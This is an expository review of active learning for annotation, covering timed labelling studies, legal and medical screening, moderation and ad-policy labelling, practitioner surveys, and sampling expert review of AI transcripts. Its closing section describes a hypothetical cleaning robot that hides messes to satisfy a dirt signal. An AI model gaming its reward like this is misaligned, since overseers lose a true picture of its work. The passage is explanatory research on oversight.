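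Ambiguous or unusual cases can be hard for people as well as for the model. In *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task*, Hachey, Alex and Becker (2005) asked two doctoral students in astrophysics to mark the names of instruments, celestial objects and spectral features in research abstracts. With active learning, the model reached an F1 score of 76 after about 24,000 words, 38.5 percent fewer than the 39,000 it needed with random sampling.

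Hachey and colleagues then took 1,000 random sentences that both students had labelled and sorted them by the selection rule's score. The students disagreed on about 16 percent of the phrases in the 100 highest-scoring sentences and on 13.5 percent in the whole set. Nearly all the disagreements were about where a phrase began or ended.

The high-scoring sentences also tended to take longer to label per word. A saving of 38.5 percent would disappear if each word took 1.63 times as long. The average times that Hachey and colleagues plotted differ by a factor of less than 1.5, so active learning probably still saved time, though perhaps as little as 10 percent of it.

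Labelling time also depends on the order of the examples. Baldridge and Palmer point out that an informative example is likely to take longer if the annotator sees it before labelling many others. Times recorded in a finished project can therefore differ from the times the same examples would take in another order.

### Timed comparisons with random sampling

Settles, Craven and Friedland studied annotation times in *Active Learning with Real Annotation Costs* (2008). According to Baldridge and Palmer's summary, they found that labelling time varied between examples and between annotators. Taking this time into account could make active learning more effective, but researchers did not yet understand well how to predict it.

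Baldridge and Palmer timed two linguists, an expert and a non-expert, as they labelled clauses in Uspanteko. The expert had worked extensively on Uspanteko and was a native speaker of a closely related language. The non-expert had never worked on Uspanteko and used a dictionary. The study compared three ways of choosing clauses, each tried with and without label suggestions from the model, and each linguist labelled 560 clauses under each of the six resulting conditions. The linguists worked in rounds that included ten clauses from every condition, so that practice would not favour any of them.

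The table shows how much each condition reduced the model's error over the first 12,500 seconds (about three and a half hours) of labelling. The baseline is the same person labelling the texts in order without suggestions, which was the usual practice in language documentation.

| Choice of clauses | Suggestions | Expert | Non-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order | yes | 6.3% | 10.2% |
| Random | no | 8.9% | 13.5% |
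| Random | yes | 10.5% | 18.6% |
| Most uncertain | no | 14.2% | 19.2% |
| Most uncertain | yes | 14.5% | 11.2% |

Without suggestions, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling for both linguists, so active learning saved time in this study. Suggestions made little difference to the expert. They helped the non-expert when clauses were chosen at random, but made his results much worse when clauses were chosen by uncertainty. Baldridge and Palmer say in their abstract that he did best with random clauses and suggestions, although he did at least as well with uncertain clauses and no suggestions.

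The suggestions probably hurt because the model's guesses are least reliable on uncertain clauses. An expert can reject a bad guess quickly, while a beginner may accept it or spend time looking it up.

Both linguists' labels were also less accurate on uncertain clauses. Without suggestions, the expert's labels matched the original annotations for 70 percent of morphemes in random clauses and 61 percent in uncertain ones. For the non-expert, the figures were 74 and 60 percent. The expert had revised some of the original analysis, so her lower score on random clauses doesn't mean that she knew less. Her use of a new label for Spanish loanwords accounts for more than 7 percentage points of her overall error. When the same clause came up twice, she repeated 88 percent of her labels, and the non-expert repeated 82 percent of his.

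When Baldridge and Palmer measured time, the expert labeling uncertain clauses without suggestions was clearly ahead of the non-expert labeling random clauses with suggestions. She took 4.1 seconds per morpheme, while he took 8.0. He seemed to be ahead when progress was measured by the number of morphemes labeled, because that count ignored the difference in speed.

A later study, *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition* (Chen, Lask and colleagues, 2017), was less favourable to active learning. Two nurses marked medical problems, treatments and tests in clinical notes. The selection rule grouped similar sentences into clusters and chose the most uncertain sentence from each of the most uncertain clusters. In a simulation with about 7,200 words of labels, this rule reached an F1 score of 0.713, against 0.696 for random sampling.

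Each nurse then labeled random sentences for two hours and, a week later, sentences chosen by active learning for another two hours. The first nurse's model had an F1 score of 0.680 with random sentences and 0.666 with chosen ones. The second nurse's model scored 0.682 with random sentences and 0.691 with chosen ones. Practice may have helped active learning, because both nurses used it second.

The chosen sentences averaged 27 words, compared with 11 or 12 for the random ones, and the nurses read them more slowly. They labelled about 5.5 random sentences a minute but only 2.0 chosen ones, so a chosen sentence took about 2.8 times as long. Active learning would have needed to cut the number of sentences by 64 percent to match the labelling time of random selection.

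The nurses marked between 7.4 and 7.9 terms a minute under both methods. Most of the apparent advantage per sentence therefore came from sentences having more terms. Unlike the two linguists' labels, the nurses' labels didn't become less accurate. Chen and colleagues had trained the nurses on the guidelines and reviewed their practice labels with them, which may have helped.

*Active Learning for Named Entity Recognition in Clinical Text*, a dissertation on the same task, reports a better result. A new selection method reached an F1 score of 0.70 with about 33 percent less estimated annotation time in simulation, and up to 26.5 percent less real annotation time for one user.

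### Predicting how long a label will take

Chen and colleagues proposed predicting how long each sentence would take to annotate so that the selection rule could take this time into account. The rule could then divide a candidate's expected benefit by its expected time. If a long contract would reduce the model's error twice as much as an email but take three times as long to read, the lawyer should read the email.

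Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, used a model to estimate the hours needed to label words with their parts of speech. They reported that active learning needed 77 percent fewer hours than random sampling to reach 96.5 percent accuracy. This saving is much larger than in the timed studies, but it depends on how well the model predicts the time needed to label the sentences that active learning chooses.

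MITRE, an American research organisation, found that annotation times vary widely and are hard to predict well. The number of edits an annotator makes predicted the time fairly well, but that number is known only after the work is done. When MITRE used a different proxy for cost, active learning showed no benefit, and its report calls cost-aware active learning unlikely.

Researchers still estimate experts' hours by assuming a fixed labelling speed. *RAIDAL* (2026) describes a method for selecting sign-language videos that reached one accuracy target with 55 minutes of labelled video, compared with 69 for random sampling. The paper estimates that this saves 9.2 to 18.4 hours of expert work, based on average labelling speeds from earlier projects. There would be no saving if the selected videos took about 25 percent longer per minute to label than randomly chosen ones.

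### When a model suggests the label first

The time an expert needs to label a case also depends on how the system presents it. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* separates active sampling, which chooses the cases, from active annotation, which makes each case quicker to label, for example by giving the expert a tentative label to correct. The review argues for measuring the budget in expert time, because this counts the time saved by both methods.

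If the two savings were independent, 40 percent fewer labels and 30 percent less time per label would reduce the work by 58 percent. The results for Baldridge and Palmer's non-expert suggest that they may not be, because active learning chooses the cases where suggestions are least likely to be right.

Language models can suggest labels from the start of a project. *AnnoABSA* (Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for marking what a review comments on and whether the comment is positive. For each new text, the tool adds the ten most similar labelled texts to a language model's prompt, and the model suggests labels. Experienced annotators took 30.5 percent less time with the suggestions than without.

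*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. Three doctors and a medical student each extracted facts, such as smoking history and type of disease, from the records of 20 patients. For ten patients they searched the records themselves, and for the other ten they checked a language model's answers, which linked to the relevant passages. With the model's answers, the median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6, and accuracy rose from 68 to 89 percent.

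The model was about 69 percent accurate in an earlier test, so the reviewers seem to have corrected many of its errors. The typical patient had about 280 notes, totaling around 400,000 characters. Nobody can read that much in nine minutes, so the links probably helped mainly by showing the reviewers where to look.

Suggestions did not save time on a more subjective task. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 online workers labelled the themes of quotations from community discussions. On the main data set, workers without help took 54 seconds per quotation on average. Those with GPT-4 suggestions took 66 seconds when the interface had already highlighted the suggested labels, and about 78 seconds when it listed them as text. Workers with suggestions also had to rate the suggestions' helpfulness, which may explain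 some of the extra time.

The suggestions also changed the labels. Workers often adopted the suggestions and reported more confidence in their answers. When Schroeder and colleagues evaluated the language models against these labels, the models appeared significantly more accurate than against labels from workers who saw no suggestions. This is a serious problem if the labels are meant to be an independent check on the model.

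Suggested labels are safer when the expert can verify them. A fact in a medical record usually has a right answer that a reviewer can confirm from the source, but the theme of a quotation may have several reasonable answers, so a worker who is shown a plausible one has little reason to look for another. A project can test whether suggestions influence its experts by having them label some cases without suggestions.

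### Choosing who labels each case

Active learning usually assumes a single expert who always answers, is always right and charges the same for every label. In 2008, Pinar Donmez and Jaime Carbonell introduced proactive learning, which drops all four assumptions. The system looks for the pair of case and labeller with the highest expected value for its cost, within the budget.

A simple score for case x and labeller k is

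P(k answers x) × V(x, k) / C(x, k),

where V is the value of the answer, allowing for possible errors, and C is its cost. Suppose a paralegal charges 1 unit per document and the lawyer charges 5. Both always answer, and each document is equally likely to be relevant or not. A label with accuracy a then provides 1 − H(a) bits of information about the correct answer, where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability a. The accuracies in the table are invented.

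| Document | Labeller | Accuracy | Information (bits) | Bits per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Paralegal | 90% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Email | Lawyer | 98% | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| Contract | Paralegal | 55% | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Contract | Lawyer | 98% | 0.86 | 0.17 |

The system should send emails to the paralegal and contracts to the lawyer. Even if the lawyer read and charged for every contract but declined to answer half the time, she would still provide 0.086 bits per unit. The result depends on how the system values an unreliable label. If it divided accuracy by cost, the paralegal would score 0.55 on contracts and the lawyer 0.20, so the system would send contracts to the paralegal, whose labels for them are little better than coin tosses.

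In practice, the system has to estimate each person's accuracy, usually by giving several people the same cases or using cases with known answers. These checks use up part of the budget and are hardest to justify when the budget is small. Baldridge and Palmer suggest using such comparisons more simply, by giving fewer of the difficult cases to an annotator who is much slower or less accurate than the others.

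More recent methods differ in how thoroughly they search for a good pair of case and annotator. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) compares several of them on labels from real crowd workers. One, CEAL, evaluates every possible pair, which takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 documents and 50 annotators, there are 500,000 pairs. ActiveLab and Incremental are much faster because they choose uncertain cases but assign annotators at random. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) presents a recommender system that also considers annotators' mood and fatigue, since the best annotator in the morning may not be the best after several hours of work.

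Choosing labellers by accuracy is harder when the labels are preferences, because two people with different values may disagree without either being wrong. A system that treats agreement with the majority as accuracy would gradually stop asking people with minority views.

### Dividing a budget between weak and expert labels

The cheaper labeller may also be a model. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studied how to divide a budget between expert labels and cheaper, less accurate weak labels. The correct answers in existing data sets of yes-or-no questions served as expert labels, and a language model with 0.5 billion parameters produced the weak ones. An expert label cost $1 and a weak one $0.10 in an invented currency, so $64 could buy 64 expert labels or 640 weak ones.

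Mallen and Belrose trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on the weak labels and then on the expert ones. Buying only weak labels was best with budgets of up to $64, a mixture was best between $256 and $512, and buying only expert labels was best from $1,024 upwards. Weak labels help at first because they are right often enough to improve the model. Once the model has learned most of what it can from them, another dollar improves it more if spent on an expert label.

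They also tried using uncertainty sampling to choose which examples the expert would label, after training the model on the weak labels. The table gives accuracies averaged over three data sets, each for the best mixture of labels found at that budget. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs.

| Budget | Random expert cases | Uncertain expert cases | Random cases, with two examples in each prompt |
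|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60 ± 3% | 60 ± 2% | 63 ± 7% |
| $65 | 70 ± 2% | 70 ± 2% | 75 ± 2% |
| $257 | 77 ± 2% | 79 ± 1% | 77 ± 3% |
| $1,025 | 82 ± 2% | 82 ± 2% | 84 ± 1% |
| $4,097 | 87 ± 1% | 87 ± 1% | 88 ± 1% |

Uncertainty sampling was ahead only at $257, and that lead was within the error bars. But at $17 and $65 the best mixture contained no expert labels, so the rule had nothing to choose. At $4,097 it contained no weak labels, so the model had no earlier training on the task from which to judge its uncertainty. Only the $257 and $1,025 budgets test the rule, so the results are weak evidence for or against it. Putting two labelled examples in each prompt, which needs no selection rule, gave a larger gain at $65 and $1,025.

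With a budget of $257, 90 percent of the labels in the best mixture were weak. If the whole budget was spent, there were about 1,220 weak labels for $122 and 135 expert labels for $135, a nearly even split of the money. At $1,025, the best mixture without uncertainty sampling still included 30 percent weak labels, although expert labels alone did better in the broader results over five data sets. Those weak labels would have used only about 4 percent of the money, so the two results hardly differ in practice.

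The prices leave out the cost of training the small model that produced the weak labels. That model learned from 8,000 correct answers for each task, which would cost $8,000 at the price of an expert label, almost twice the largest budget in the table. A user with a ready-made language model or a willing non-expert would avoid this cost, but the weak labels would differ in quality, and the best division of the budget would change.

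The dollar thresholds also depend on the model. In another of Mallen and Belrose's tests, 256 expert labels were enough to draw out most of a 70-billion-parameter model's knowledge, but even 1,024 were not reliably enough for the 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92 percent accuracy with only ten labels. For the much stronger models available since 2024, expert labels alone may be the best choice at far smaller budgets, at least on tasks already largely within the model's ability.

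*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares labels from people and from language models for detecting hate speech on TikTok. None of the four selection rules tested reliably beat random sampling with either source of labels. Entropy sampling came closest, with the best average performance over the learning curve in 11 of 12 combinations of label source and classifier, but only by a small margin. Active learning made human labelling cheaper, but at scale human labelling still cost more than using a language model.

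## Records from systems in use and reports from practitioners

Lawyers, medical researchers and internet companies mostly use active learning to find rare cases. Few of them have the resources to repeat a project with random sampling, so most comparisons come from researchers who reconstruct a finished project or run a small experiment alongside a working system.

### Legal document review

In a US lawsuit, one side can require the other to hand over every document on a certain subject. The other side must then make a reasonable search of its files, which may hold hundreds of thousands of emails. When a model helps decide which documents people read, lawyers call the process technology-assisted review.

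The aim is to find nearly all the relevant documents, and the model's accuracy matters only insofar as it helps do that. Reviewers measure success by recall, the share of all relevant documents they have found. People usually read each document before it leaves the firm, so the effort is measured by the total number they read, whether to train the model or to check its results.

Cormack and Grossman (2014), in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, compared three workflows:

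- In continuous active learning, reviewers label 1,000 documents found by a keyword search. The model trains on these, and the reviewers read the 1,000 documents it now ranks as most likely to be relevant. They repeat this until they have found enough.
- In simple active learning, reviewers start with the same 1,000 documents but then label the ones the model is least certain about. Once the model seems good enough, they stop training it and read its ranking from the top.
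- In simple passive learning, reviewers train the model on random documents and then read its ranking from the top.

The first workflow uses relevance sampling, which tends to pick redundant examples. This matters little here, because the reviewers have to read the relevant documents anyway and labelling them adds no work.

Cormack and Grossman used eight review tasks. Four came from a research competition with a collection of 723,537 documents, and four came from real legal matters, each with about 294,000 to 1.1 million documents. A program stood in for the reviewer by looking up decisions people had made in earlier reviews. The table shows how many documents, in thousands, a reviewer would have read to reach 75 percent recall.

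| Task | Share relevant | Continuous | Uncertainty sampling | Random training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial forecasts | 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 99 |
| Prepaid commodity deals | 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 56 |
| Regulator's request A | 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 85 |
| Subpoena C | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Fantasy football and gambling | 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 35 |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 26 |
| Regulator's request B | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 20 |
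| Regulator's request D | 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 37 |

Continuous active learning required 43 to 94 percent less reading than random training. The savings were largest on the three tasks with the smallest shares of relevant documents, but they were smallest on the subpoena, where the share was only slightly larger.

The last two columns make the other workflows look better than they would in practice, because Cormack and Grossman chose the best training set size for each task in hindsight. For request A, uncertainty sampling required 12,000 documents with a training set of 8,000, but 42,000 with one of 5,000 and 210,000 with one of 2,000. A lawyer who stopped training too early would have lost most of the benefit. Continuous active learning avoids this decision because training and review are the same activity.

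The keyword search mattered most when relevant documents were very rare. In seven of the tasks, starting from 1,000 random documents instead added at most 4,000 documents to the number that had to be read. In the task on financial forecasts, it raised the total from 6,000 to 637,000, because the random documents included only two relevant ones, too few to train the model properly. Dasgupta's analysis of short intervals predicts this kind of difficulty.

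Some lawyers had argued that a training set must be random, or the model would overlook whole classes of relevant documents. Cormack and Grossman answered with the example of a collection of a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, in which 1 percent of each are relevant. A random training set of 1,100 would include about 100 spreadsheets, and there is a 37 percent chance that none of those would be relevant. The model might then classify every spreadsheet as irrelevant. The example shows that random training can also miss a class of relevant documents, but Cormack and Grossman did not measure recall separately for rare kinds of document, so their work does not show how often continuous active learning has the same problem.

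Two features of the test may favour continuous active learning, their preferred method. Cormack had helped develop it, and in the four competition tasks the simulated reviewer's decisions came from his own earlier entries, which used it. In the four legal matters, documents that nobody had read in the original review counted as irrelevant, so a method got no credit for finding relevant documents that the original search had missed. These features could explain part of a twofold difference more easily than the eightfold difference for request A. The simulated reviewer also always judged a given document the same way, and counting documents assumes that each takes the same time to read, which the timed studies of annotators contradict.

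Grossman and Cormack quote a 2015 ruling in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, in which a New York judge cited the study and wrote that the starting documents are "much less significant" with continuous active learning. That fits seven of the eight tasks, but the one on financial forecasts is a serious exception. They also quote their 2011 comparison, in which manual review found 25 to 80 percent of the relevant documents and technology-assisted review found 67 to 86 percent. One of the two assisted methods used no machine learning, so the comparison is only weak evidence for active learning.

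Courts have accepted these methods, but Grossman reported in *Vetting and Validation of AI Enabled Tools* (January 2021) that lawyers still disputed what makes a review process reasonable and how to tell whether its result is acceptable. No organisation certified the tools or set standards for them.

### Screening studies and deciding when to stop

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. A database search may return thousands of abstracts, and the reviewers have to pick out the few dozen that belong. ASReview, a free program first developed at Utrecht University, works much like continuous active learning. It shows the reviewer the abstract it ranks as most likely to be relevant, then uses her decision to update the ranking. Missing a single trial might change the review's conclusion, so reviewers often aim to find at least 95 percent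 of the relevant studies.

Researchers in this field often report the work saved compared with reading in random order:

work saved = share of documents left unread − (1 − recall).

Someone who reads abstracts in random order has to read 95 percent of them to reach 95 percent recall. She leaves 5 percent unread, but the formula counts this as a saving of zero. If a program lets her reach the same recall after reading 30 percent, the saving is 65 percent.

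This is an easier baseline to beat than a model trained on random examples. In the legal task on financial forecasts, continuous active learning reached 75 percent recall after the reviewer had read 0.8 percent of the collection, a saving of 74 percent. With random training, the reviewer had to read 13.7 percent, still a saving of 61 percent. The sixteenfold difference in reading changed the saving by only 13 percentage points. Most of the saving would have come from using any ranking at all, so a high figure for work saved doesn't show that active selection was responsible.

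In a simulation, the researcher knows when the reviewer has reached 95 percent recall, but a real reviewer can't tell because she doesn't know how many relevant abstracts remain unread. Suppose 50 of 5,000 abstracts are relevant, and she has found 45 of them after reading 1,000. Her recall is 90 percent, but she knows only that she has found 45 relevant studies and that new ones have become rare.

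One common rule is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant abstracts in a row, such as 100. If the five missing studies are scattered at random among the remaining 4,000, she has an 88 percent chance of reading 100 more without finding any. A good ranking would put them nearer the top and make the rule safer. But the studies still missing may well be those the model ranks too low, perhaps because they use unusual terms.

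She could instead check a random sample of the remaining 4,000 abstracts, but she would need to read about 1,800 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. That is almost twice as many as it took to find the first 45.

In a third approach, the reviewer first reads documents at random until she has found k relevant ones, which she keeps as targets and doesn't show to the model. She then uses active learning and stops when she has found all the targets this way. If she has found a share r of all relevant documents, the chance that she has found every target is about rᵏ. With ten targets and a recall of 70 percent, the chance is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent, so she is unlikely to stop with a recall that low.

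The number of random documents this guarantee requires depends on how rare the relevant ones are. In the legal task on fantasy football, finding ten targets would take about 820 random documents, a small addition to the 11,000 that active learning required. In the task on financial forecasts, it would take about 4,000, compared with 6,000 for active learning. In the medical example, 95 percent confidence in a recall of at least 95 percent would require 31 of the 50 relevant studies as targets. Finding that many at random would mean reading about 60 percent of the abstracts, which would eliminate most of the saving.

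Cormack and Grossman left the best stopping rule to later research. In their eight tasks, new relevant documents became noticeably rarer at about 70 percent recall, and further review found very few above 80 percent. They also mention estimating recall by fitting a normal distribution to the scores of the relevant documents found so far. This avoids extra reading, but it could fail if some relevant documents are so unlike the rest that the model gives them very low scores.

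American court rules let lawyers stop searching when the burden of continuing outweighs the likely benefit. A drop in the rate at which they find relevant documents is therefore useful evidence, even if they can't tell from it how many remain. Medical reviewers can rely less on this argument, because a single trial they miss could reverse their finding.

### Content moderation at OpenAI

In 2022, OpenAI used active learning to train a model that detects sexual, hateful, violent and harassing text, as well as content about self-harm (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, 2022). Some of these categories were rare. Of the user prompts sampled, 0.04 percent involved self-harm and 0.017 percent contained hateful threats.

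Because they had so few real examples, the developers first had to create some. They asked GPT-3, a language model, to write texts about self-harm, varying details such as the narrator, the setting and the writing style. Labelling these texts gave people practice and produced enough data to train a first model. This served the same purpose as the lawyers' keyword search.

The regular loop began with a large random sample of users' texts, which the current model scored for each category. Three methods then chose texts from this sample for labelling: random selection, selection of texts that scored above a threshold in some category, and uncertainty sampling. Finally, the system weighted each group by the square root of its size so that no single source dominated. A group 100 times as large as another had only ten times the weight.

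Markov and colleagues compared this loop with random sampling. Both versions started with 6,000 labelled texts from public sources. In each of three rounds, the system scored 500,000 texts from users and chose about 2,000 for labelling. The table shows the share of labelled texts that belonged to a category, and how many examples 2,000 labels would provide at that rate.

| Category | Random: share | Random: number | Active: share | Active: number |
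|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | 69 | 40% | 809 |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 30 | 25.53% | 511 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 10 | 9.92% | 198 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 2 | 1.85% | 37 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.6 | 0.67% | 13 |

A round of randomly chosen texts would often have included no hateful threats. After three rounds, the model trained on actively chosen texts had improved more in every category than the one trained on randomly chosen texts. Markov and colleagues report gains of up to tenfold for rare categories and call active learning "a necessity" for this kind of work.

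This is stronger evidence than most records from working systems, because both versions used real traffic and the same number of labelled texts. But Markov and colleagues ran each version only once and tested both on about 5,500 texts from users. If those were a random sample, about five would have involved self-harm and one or two would have contained hateful threats, which is too few to measure improvement reliably. The researchers may have added rare cases to the test set, but they don't say so.

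The experiment also doesn't show which of the three methods produced the gain. Labelling texts with high scores is bound to find more undesired content, while uncertainty sampling may do more to correct the model's mistakes. Random sampling finds few rare cases, but it can catch harmful texts that the model scores low. It also lets the developers estimate how common each category is, which would be harder with texts selected by the other two methods.

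Counting labels leaves out much of the human work. The developers held regular meetings to settle ambiguous cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. Overall agreement was a poor way to check the labellers, because someone who marked every text as safe would be right about self-harm more than 99.9 percent of the time. For each category, the auditors instead checked ten texts labelled as undesired and ten that the model rated as probably undesired.

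The developers looked for further mistakes by splitting the training data in half, training a model on each half and using it to predict the labels of the other. They audited some of the texts where the label and the prediction disagreed. If more than 30 percent of the audited labels were wrong, people relabelled all the disputed texts.

### Expert labels for Google's advertisements

In August 2025, Google Research's *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* described a different way of finding cases near a model's decision boundary. The task was to detect ads that break Google's policies, such as clickbait, which made up less than 1 percent of the ads shown. Experts can judge such cases well, but their time is expensive.

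A language model first labels a large collection of ads as clickbait or benign. The system then groups similar ads into clusters, separately for each label. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps with a benign one, the system looks for pairs of ads that are close neighbours but have opposite labels, and sends them to the experts. For example, the model may have labelled one ad for a diet pill as clickbait and an almost identical one as benign. Either one of the labels is wrong or the difference between the ads matters, and the model can learn from the experts' answer in both cases.

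The developers train the model on the experts' labels and repeat the process. According to joejoe1313 (2025), a blogger whose summary has the same title as Google's post, the experiment took five or six rounds and replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with 250 to 450 from experts. A model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with the experts 55 to 65 percent better than one trained on the crowd labels.

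Google measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the model and the expert agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If 1 percent of ads are clickbait and the model labels every ad benign, it agrees with the expert 99 percent of the time, but κ is 0. If it detects half of the clickbait without any false alarms, agreement rises only to 99.5 percent, while κ rises to 0.66. An improvement of 55 to 65 percent in κ is therefore a relative gain on this scale and doesn't mean that the model was right about 55 to 65 percent more ads.

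The experiment reduced the number of labels by a factor of about 220 to 400. The 10,000-fold reduction in the headline is the largest for Google's production systems, and the company reports that quality stayed the same or improved. A reduction of that size would leave only ten of 100,000 labels, so the figure presumably refers to systems that had used far larger training sets, though the summary gives no label counts for them.

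The two training sets differed in who labelled the ads as well as in how the system chose them, and better labels alone might have made a large difference. Suppose 1 percent of 100,000 ads are clickbait, and crowd workers recognise all of these but also mislabel 2 percent of the benign ads. They would label 1,000 ads correctly as clickbait and 1,980 wrongly, so about two thirds of the clickbait labels would be false. These error rates are invented, but they show how a small set of careful labels could be more useful than a much larger set of careless ones, even without active learning.

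Separating the two effects would require at least one more version of the experiment, in which experts label the same number of ads chosen without the clustering method. Choosing ads purely at random would be a weak test, because fewer than five in 450 would be clickbait on average, and almost any method that finds more would do better. In a fairer comparison, experts would label equal numbers of ads drawn at random from those the language model called clickbait and from those it called benign. That would show whether looking for overlapping clusters adds anything beyond a better balance of classes and better labels.

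The method may also miss a whole kind of clickbait. If the language model labels it all as benign, there may be no cluster of opposite labels nearby, in which case the experts will never see it. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner's network missed one of two triangles for a similar reason. OpenAI's loop was partly protected against this because it always included some randomly chosen texts for labelling.

### What practitioners report

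Companies and researchers seldom publish accounts of annotation projects that went badly, so surveys can reveal problems that case studies miss. In 2009, Katrin Tomanek and Fredrik Olsson surveyed people who work on language processing. Only 20 percent had used active learning to support annotation, although many knew of it. The others doubted it would work in practice or thought the annotation software would take too much effort to build. Those who had used it reported difficulty choosing examples and designing the interface, and said annotators had to wait while the model retrained.

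The same two researchers helped repeat the survey more than 15 years later. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, report on 144 people who completed the new survey online between December 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 138 had at some point lacked labelled data, and 120 of those had tried a computational method to deal with the shortage. Sixty-three of the 120 had used active learning.

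That is 53 percent of those who had tried such a method and 44 percent of all respondents. The rise from 20 percent in 2009 doesn't show how much adoption has grown, because neither survey was a random sample and the recruitment may have favoured users. Romberg and colleagues sent personal invitations to 601 people who had written papers on active learning. Answers came from 44 countries, but Europe, particularly Germany, was overrepresented. Most respondents worked in universities, and the survey was only in English.

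Among respondents who had not used active learning, 49 percent said they lacked the expertise, 37 percent expected setup to take too much work, and 32 percent knew of no suitable software. A quarter had never heard of it. Only 14 percent doubted that it was effective. These obstacles resemble those of 2009, except for waiting times. More than half of those who had used active learning would now accept a one-day wait between rounds.

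Romberg and colleagues also asked about recent projects and received details of 33 that had used human annotators since 2020. Uncertainty sampling was the most common selection rule, even though many newer rules exist. Thirty-nine percent of the projects stopped when the budget ran out, and 30 percent when the model did well enough on a separate set of labelled examples. Only 12 percent used a formal stopping rule.

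The respondents considered 91 percent of these projects successful, but only 67 percent thought that active learning was effective. Twenty-eight of the 33 would use it again. When it disappointed them, they blamed unsuitable tools, setup effort and poor model performance more often than a failure to reduce the work. The most common obstacle among users was hard cases, which fits the finding that annotators disagree more and work more slowly on examples that active learning selects.

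Most respondents thought that language models had not made labelling by people unnecessary. Of the 138 who had lacked labelled data, 80 percent agreed that many problems will still require supervised learning, and 94 percent agreed that a shortage of labels remains a limit. Only 30 percent thought that model-generated text could solve the shortage for their own tasks. However, these respondents had struggled to get labels, which makes them more likely than others to think that labels matter.

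The answers are also dated on the subject of language models. The survey closed in January 2025, and only two of the 33 projects had used a model with a billion parameters or more. Respondents expected language models to take over some of the annotation, and in the more recent comparison on hate speech, a model already cost less at scale than human labellers. The survey is better evidence that problems with software and expertise held back active learning in early 2025 than that active learning will remain useful.

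None of these answers measures how many labels the projects saved. That would have required training a second model on randomly chosen examples. Twelve percent of the respondents who had avoided active learning said one reason was that its benefit is hard to estimate in advance, and Romberg and colleagues count this difficulty among the main obstacles to wider use.

A team can roughly estimate how much active learning helps by labelling some cases at random. With a budget of 1,000 labels, it might train one model on 200 random examples and another on the first 200 chosen by active learning, then test both on 200 further random examples. It could then use all the labels in the final training set, so the comparison would take much less labelling than a second project. This method would work well for two classes of similar size. If only 2 percent of the cases are relevant, though, the test set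 would contain about four relevant ones, too few to tell the models apart unless one is far better.

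## Directing expert review of AI systems: training, measuring and finding failures

Developers who want experts to check an AI system's work have the same problem as the lawyer with 10,000 documents and time to read 200. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with an office-cleaning robot. The best measure of the robot's work might be how happy the user would be after studying the result for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the designers have to rely mostly on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that learns only from visible dirt may hide a mess instead of cleaning it up.

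Amodei and colleagues suggested giving the robot its true evaluation for only a small fraction of its attempts. The designers could choose these attempts at random, or let the robot request the evaluations that would teach it the most. The robot would also have to learn which easily obtained signals predict the true evaluation, and when. They outlined experiments on Atari games but did not run them. A year later, Christiano and colleagues tried something similar in experiments where people compared video clips, with mixed results.

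This proposal uses expert review to train a system. Developers may also want to measure how often a system fails, or to find and deal with individual failures. Each purpose requires expert review of different cases.

### Three uses for 200 reviews

Suppose an AI system has produced 10,000 transcripts, which record what it did during each task, and an expert can review 200 of them. An automatic score has flagged 500 transcripts as suspicious. Although nobody knows these rates yet, 30 percent of the flagged transcripts and 1 percent of the 9,500 routine ones contain a failure. That makes 150 failures among the flagged transcripts and 95 among the routine ones, for an overall failure rate of 2.45 percent.

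The table shows the expected results of different ways of dividing the expert's 200 reviews. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimated failure rate.

| Review plan | Routine | Flagged | Failures found | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 190 | about 10 | 5 | 1.09 |
| Most precise estimate | 161 | 39 | 13 | 0.83 |
| Equal groups | 100 | 100 | 31 | 0.97 |
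| Mostly flagged | 60 | 140 | 43 | 1.24 |
| Only flagged | 0 | 200 | 60 | no estimate |

To estimate the overall failure rate, the developer measures the rate in each group, multiplies it by the group's share of all transcripts (0.95 for routine and 0.05 for flagged), and adds the results. Without this weighting, the plan with equal groups would give an estimate of 15.5 percent, more than six times the true rate.

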